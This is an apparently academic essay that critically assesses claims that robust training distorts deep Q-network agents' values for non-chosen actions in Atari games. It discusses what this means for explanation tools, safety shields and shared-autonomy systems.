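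Li and colleagues prove that any state that breaks the consistency assumption lies within ε of an exact tie or a jump in the optimal Q-values. State one in Theorem 3.3 is such a state if the points between the two states are also possible states, because the tie is only 0.024 away. If the true gap there were 0.011 instead of 0.005, the tie would lie outside the ball and the accurate linear function would be robust. The theorem therefore depends on a near-tie, so its practical importance depends on how common near-ties are.

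Li and colleagues consider exceptions very rare. They estimate that these states fill a volume of around ε^d, where d is the number of dimensions of the state space, which for images is a minute fraction. But their proof covers only problems with continuous Q-values and a finite number of states where actions tie for best. Such ties usually form a boundary between regions where different actions are best. In a unit square where "left" is best in one half and "right" in the other, the states within 0.05 of the boundary make up 10 per cent of the area. The states within 0.05 of a single tied point would make up less than 1 per cent.

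The full assumption is also a strong one in a continuous space. If no step shorter than ε changes the optimal action, then no chain of such steps does either, so one action must be best everywhere the chains can reach. The assumption is more plausible for Atari, where the true frames are separate pictures. When a car or a chicken moves, some pixels usually change by far more than the one brightness level the adversary is allowed. A slightly altered frame still shows the same situation, so the best action stays the same even in a near-tie.

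Near-ties can therefore be common in Atari without breaking the consistency assumption. They would still make training harder, because the network has to keep two almost equal values in the right order over the whole ball. Theorem 3.3 isolates this difficulty. If its two states are the only ones that exist, the assumption holds, and the conflict arises only because a linear function also assigns values to the points between them.

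As evidence for their assumption, Li and colleagues show attacked frames in which the optimal action is unchanged. They also found that CAR-DQN agents scored almost the same with and without attack throughout training, in four games and with five random seeds. These scores show that an agent can be robust without losing points, but they are weak evidence about near-ties, where choosing the wrong action barely lowers the score. Between 94.7 and 98.5 per cent of the same agents' actions were certified. Certification reflects how clearly the network separates its top action from the rest, so a network that exaggerates the gaps between action values would also do well.

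Korkmaz's experiment suggests that near-ties are common in at least one game. In BankHeist, the standard agent lost only 19 per cent of its score on average when it had to take its second-best action, though some of those actions may have done the same thing as the best one. A wasted step also does little harm, which again suggests that near-ties are common. Neither Korkmaz nor Li and colleagues count the near-ties in any game. The saved-game test suggested earlier would also measure the true gaps and show whether the robust agents' errors are concentrated where those gaps are smallest.

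## What follows for interpreting and trusting robust agents

Korkmaz's call to reconsider robust training rests on what she calls "a fundamental trade-off between safety and alignment". She uses both terms more narrowly than usual. "Safety" means only robustness to small changes in the input. "Alignment" means that the Q-values rank the actions correctly, so a misaligned agent might play Freeway very well and still be wrong about which of two bad moves is worse.

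In the supplement, Korkmaz also writes that the promises of certified safety "in fact do not hold", but her experiments don't show this. A certificate guarantees only that small perturbations can't change the top action, and she doesn't report any certified action that changed. Her warning against releasing certified agents without checking them for other weaknesses is better supported.

Korkmaz also uses "counterfactual" in a weaker sense than in causal inference, the study of cause and effect, where a counterfactual usually concerns a particular event that has already happened. If a chicken in Freeway stepped forward and a car hit it, the counterfactual question is whether the same car would have missed it if the chicken had waited. A Q-value is instead a forecast made before the action, averaged over everything that might happen next. The forecast and the counterfactual answer match only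 if nothing in the game is random. Her experiments test the forecasts, so they can't establish her broader claim that standard agents have an inherent ability to reason counterfactually.

### The comparison with human brains

Korkmaz also calls the robust agents misaligned because they value options differently from the way people do. Her main evidence about people is a brain-imaging experiment by Miriam Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2016). As Korkmaz describes it, they found a brain structure that compares the values of chosen and unchosen options, and these values accurately predicted people's decisions.

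This supports the idea that people's brains keep track of the options they turn down, but it isn't evidence that standard Atari agents do so in a similar way. Korkmaz's experiments had no human players and didn't compare any agent's Q-values with a person's judgements. A standard agent could rank its actions better than a robust agent does without ranking them as a person would.

Researchers could fairly easily show people saved frames from a game, ask them to rank the possible moves, and compare their rankings with each agent's. But even a close match wouldn't show that the agent was safe, since people also misjudge the options they reject.

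### Explanations that depend on unchosen actions

Inaccurate values for non-optimal actions could mislead people trying to understand an agent. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* that people naturally ask "why this action instead of that one?", a question that existing explanations often overlook. One way to answer is to compare the agent's estimates for the two actions. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) does this by splitting each estimate according to when the agent expects the rewards. In one example, firing brings a reward sooner than waiting does, but makes no difference in the long term.

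Other tools use Q-values to find the moments that matter most. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that picks out short stretches of play for people to watch, scores the importance of each state as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

*From Actions to Words* (2025) describes a measure of the gap between the agent's best and worst actions. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes a similar approach that treats a state as critical if the gap between its highest and lowest action scores exceeds a threshold.

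Suppose the three actions from the opening example are moves in a driving game: A turns left, B turns right, and C collects 5 points and ends the game. Their true values are 10, 9 and 5, but the agent estimates them at 10, 2 and 7.

| Question | Answer from the agent's Q-values | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much worse is turning right than turning left? | 8 points | 1 point |
| What is the next-best move after turning left? | Ending the game | Turning right |
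| How important is this state? | 8 | 5 |

A developer who relied on these answers would think turning right was a serious mistake, when it is nearly as good as turning left. Watching the agent play wouldn't correct this impression, because the agent always turns left. The error could also change which states HIGHLIGHTS selects. If another state had a correctly estimated importance of 7, a one-state summary would show the wrong state.

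The explanation would still be accurate about the agent, which did give the right turn a value of 2. It would be false only as a statement about the game. It might be very useful to someone debugging the agent, but it would mislead someone who wanted advice on how to drive.

The size of the errors, which Korkmaz doesn't measure, determines how misleading these tools would be for her robust agents. Uniform overestimation wouldn't change any of the answers in the table. In the numerical example for her Theorem 3.7, the distortion swaps the order of the two non-optimal actions but raises the importance score only from 0.91 to 1.01, because those two actions have almost the same value.

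Some explanations depend less on Q-values. COViz, the tool in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), simulates what happens after an action the agent didn't take and shows the outcome next to that of the chosen action. It can also show the agent's value estimates for both actions as bars. If the estimate for the other action is very low but the simulation shows a harmless detour, the viewer can see that the estimate is wrong. Distorted values could still affect which examples the viewer sees, since COViz uses the value function to pick the most contrasting pairs, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

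"Counterfactual explanation" can also mean finding a similar state in which the agent would act differently, as in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026). Finding such a state requires knowing only where the top-ranked action changes, so the explanation could be correct even if the agent misestimates the values of all its other actions.

### Readable gradients in robust image classifiers

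Research on image classifiers had suggested that robust training makes neural networks easier to interpret. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues reported in 2019 that the gradients of robust classifiers, which show how each pixel affects the output, tend to follow the outlines of objects, while those of standard classifiers look more like noise. Later researchers found similar gradients in classifiers made robust by other methods.

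Korkmaz's finding doesn't contradict this, because a network's gradients could highlight the right parts of the screen even if its estimates for unchosen actions were wrong. But clearer gradients may not carry over to game-playing agents. In *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Korkmaz calculated which change to each frame would most quickly turn an agent away from its top action, then found the single pattern that best summarised these changes across many frames. The patterns for SA-DDQN agents differed from those for standard agents and fluctuated much more over time. She didn't test whether people could interpret the patterns, so the question remains open.

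### Agents that always take their top action

An agent that always takes its top-ranked action never acts on its other Q-values, so errors in them needn't lower its score. In *Increasing the Action Gap*, Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) change these values on purpose to widen the gap between the best action and the rest. They point out that only the Q-values of optimal actions matter if a problem can be solved exactly. In practice, estimates contain errors, and a wider gap makes those errors less likely to put the wrong action on top.

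One of the methods they study, advantage learning, subtracts an extra amount from each action's training target:

new target = ordinary target − α · [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

Here V(s) is the highest Q-value in the state, and α is at least 0 and less than 1. The top action loses nothing, because its Q-value equals V(s). If the network can represent the values exactly, training settles at gaps that are 1/(1 − α) times the true ones. With α = 0.5, true values of 10, 9 and 5 become 10, 8 and 0, which preserves their order but makes the second and third values wrong.

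The consistent Bellman operator, another of their methods, can reverse the order. It assumes that if an action leaves the agent in the same state, the agent will take that action again. Suppose that A and B both return the agent to the state it started in, which fits the original numbers. With a discount factor of 0.9, repeating A for ever earns 1 point a step, worth 10 in total, while repeating B for ever earns nothing. The values of A, B and C become 10, 0 and 5, so C ranks above B, as it does in the estimates of 10, 2 and 7. These values are correct if the agent keeps repeating the action, but wrong if it takes the action only once.

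In Bellemare and colleagues' tests on 60 Atari games, advantage learning scored significantly higher than ordinary DQN in 37 and lower in one. *Bellman operator convergence enhancements in reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025) still treats preserving the best action and widening the gaps as the two key properties of a well-behaved training rule.

These results make it hard to argue that inaccurate values for non-optimal actions are a defect in themselves, but they don't fully justify robust training. Bellemare and colleagues prove that, with exact representation, their methods eventually rank a truly optimal action first and give it the correct value. There is no such theorem for the SA-DQN regulariser. It favours whichever action the network currently ranks first, so it could in principle help a wrong first choice persist. The effects on overestimation also seem to differ. In Space Invaders,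 the gap-widening methods produced lower and more realistic values than DQN did, whereas the values of Korkmaz's robust agents were higher.

Korkmaz proposes that designers should widen the gap only as long as the other actions stay in the right order. Advantage learning keeps them in order in theory, but the consistent Bellman operator does not in the example above. Whether a wrong order does any harm depends on what people use the other actions' values for.

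### When the other values matter

The values of non-optimal actions matter most when something prevents the agent from taking its top action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the agent supplies a ranked list of actions, and a separate program called a shield carries out the first one that satisfies a safety rule. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Q-values to find the best permitted action when the shield rules out the agent's choice. If a shield blocked A in the example, the agent would take C even though B is better.

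Korkmaz's comparison between agents is weak evidence about the accuracy of their estimates, but it is directly relevant to anyone planning to add a shield. When it had to take its second-ranked action in BankHeist, the robust agent lost more than twice as much of its score as the standard agent did. But her test replaced actions in random states, whereas a shield would intervene only in dangerous ones. The shield would also check the replacement, so a bad ranking should lower the score without breaking the safety rule. An agent that trains with the shield in place can learn from the replacements as well, so the problem is most serious for a shield added after training.

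A person may also want to overrule the agent. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an assistant that helps people land a simulated spacecraft or a real quadrotor drone. The assistant rules out actions with low Q-values and takes the remaining action closest to what the user did. An action is allowed if

Q(s, a) − min Q ≥ (1 − α) · (max Q − min Q)

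where α now sets how much the assistant tolerates poor choices. With α = 0.4 and the correct values of 10, 9 and 5, the cut-off is 8, so the user may turn right but may not end the game. With the estimates of 10, 2 and 7, the cut-off is 6.8. The assistant would now let the user end the game, but would overrule a right turn.

*Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) proposes an agent that offers doctors several treatments that are about equally good, so that the doctors can consider side effects or a patient's preferences. The agent has to recognise when treatments have nearly equal values, and a regulariser that pushes the top two values apart could hide a good alternative from the doctor.

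A fallback rule could fail in a similar way. Suppose the agent hands control to a person whenever it estimates that the gap between the values of its best and worst actions is above 6. In the driving example, the true gap is 5 but the agent estimates it at 8, so it would hand over control unnecessarily. If it underestimated the gap instead, it could keep control when it should hand over.

Later training may also reuse the values. Reddy and colleagues' method lets developers train an agent in simulation and then adjust it with a real user. If A stopped working after the move to the real task, an agent with the wrong ranking would try C first. More training could correct this, but it would take time. Some robust training methods also depend on estimates for bad actions. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, describe WocaR-RL,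 a method that puts more weight on states where the worst action would do the most damage. A separate network estimates that damage, and its errors would direct training to the wrong states. They found that the published code leaves out this weighting.

Korkmaz doesn't test any of these uses. Her results are a reason to check a robust agent's value estimates before relying on them, but they don't show how much harm the errors would do in practice.

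### Changes in brightness, rotation and blur

Korkmaz has also reported that robust agents can be more sensitive than standard ones to ordinary changes in the picture. *Adversarial Training Blocks Generalization in Neural Policies* contains an early version of this claim, and the fuller account is in Korkmaz (2023), *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*. She altered the frames in several ways and measured each agent's performance drop, again on a scale from 0 to 1. The results for BankHeist, averaged over 10 runs, were:

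| Change to the picture | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Standard agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| Change of perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Shift by one pixel in each direction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 |

These figures don't show that robust agents are more fragile. Most of the changes ruined all three agents' scores, so they could reveal little difference between the agents, and the SA-DDQN agent was almost unaffected by a blur that ruined the standard agent's score.

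Korkmaz's evidence comes from tests that varied the strength of each change. When she raised the brightness setting by between 3.1 and 20, the robust agent's performance collapsed while the standard agent's barely changed. This is consistent with the certificates, because the robust training had protected against changes of only one brightness level. But it matters to anyone who expects a certified agent to cope with a slightly brighter screen.

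Neither this paper nor the 2026 one shows that distorted Q-values cause the fragility. In 2023, Korkmaz offered a different explanation based on spatial frequency, or how finely a change varies across the picture. Adversarial perturbations mostly add fine detail, and she argued that training against them makes agents more vulnerable to broad changes such as brightness. In the 2026 supplement, Korkmaz writes that the new analysis explains these earlier problems, but she doesn't report an experiment that connects the two.

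The connection between errors in an agent's Q-values and its sensitivity to brightness isn't obvious. A brighter screen lowers the score by changing which action has the highest Q-value, and a wide action gap should make that harder. To test for a link, researchers could train many robust agents, measure the errors in their Q-values on normal frames, and check whether the agents with the largest errors are also the most sensitive to brightness. They could get stronger evidence by correcting the values through further training and checking whether the sensitivity fell.

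### Beyond Atari

Korkmaz's results can't be applied directly to robot control or large language models, because all of her experiments on Q-values use agents that play Atari games by estimating a value for each of a small number of actions. In robot control, an action is often a set of forces that can take any value within a range, so there is no second-best action to test. Many robot control agents also learn action probabilities directly, and the robustness penalty can apply to those probabilities without involving Q-values. Large language models likewise choose words from probabilities and usually have no Q-value for each alternative.

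Recent work on robot control reports problems with value estimates, but it studies a different kind of adversary. In *UACER*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train an agent against a second agent that learns to disturb it, whereas SA-DQN protects against small changes to individual frames. They report that the Q-values fluctuate significantly because the opponent keeps changing, and they average several networks' estimates to steady them.

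*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, describes a bias opposite to the one Korkmaz infers. The agents have two networks that estimate Q-values, and training uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimation. Disturbances from the opponent make the networks disagree more, which leads to underestimation. For example, if an action is worth 10 and the networks estimate it at 8 and 12, training uses 8. Penalizing disagreement between the networks reduced this bias.

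This work shows that training for robustness can disturb value estimates in more than one way. It doesn't confirm Korkmaz's finding, because the errors come from a moving opponent and the researchers don't examine how the agents rank the actions they reject. The saved-game test suggested earlier would still work in a robot simulator, with a range of forces in place of joystick moves.
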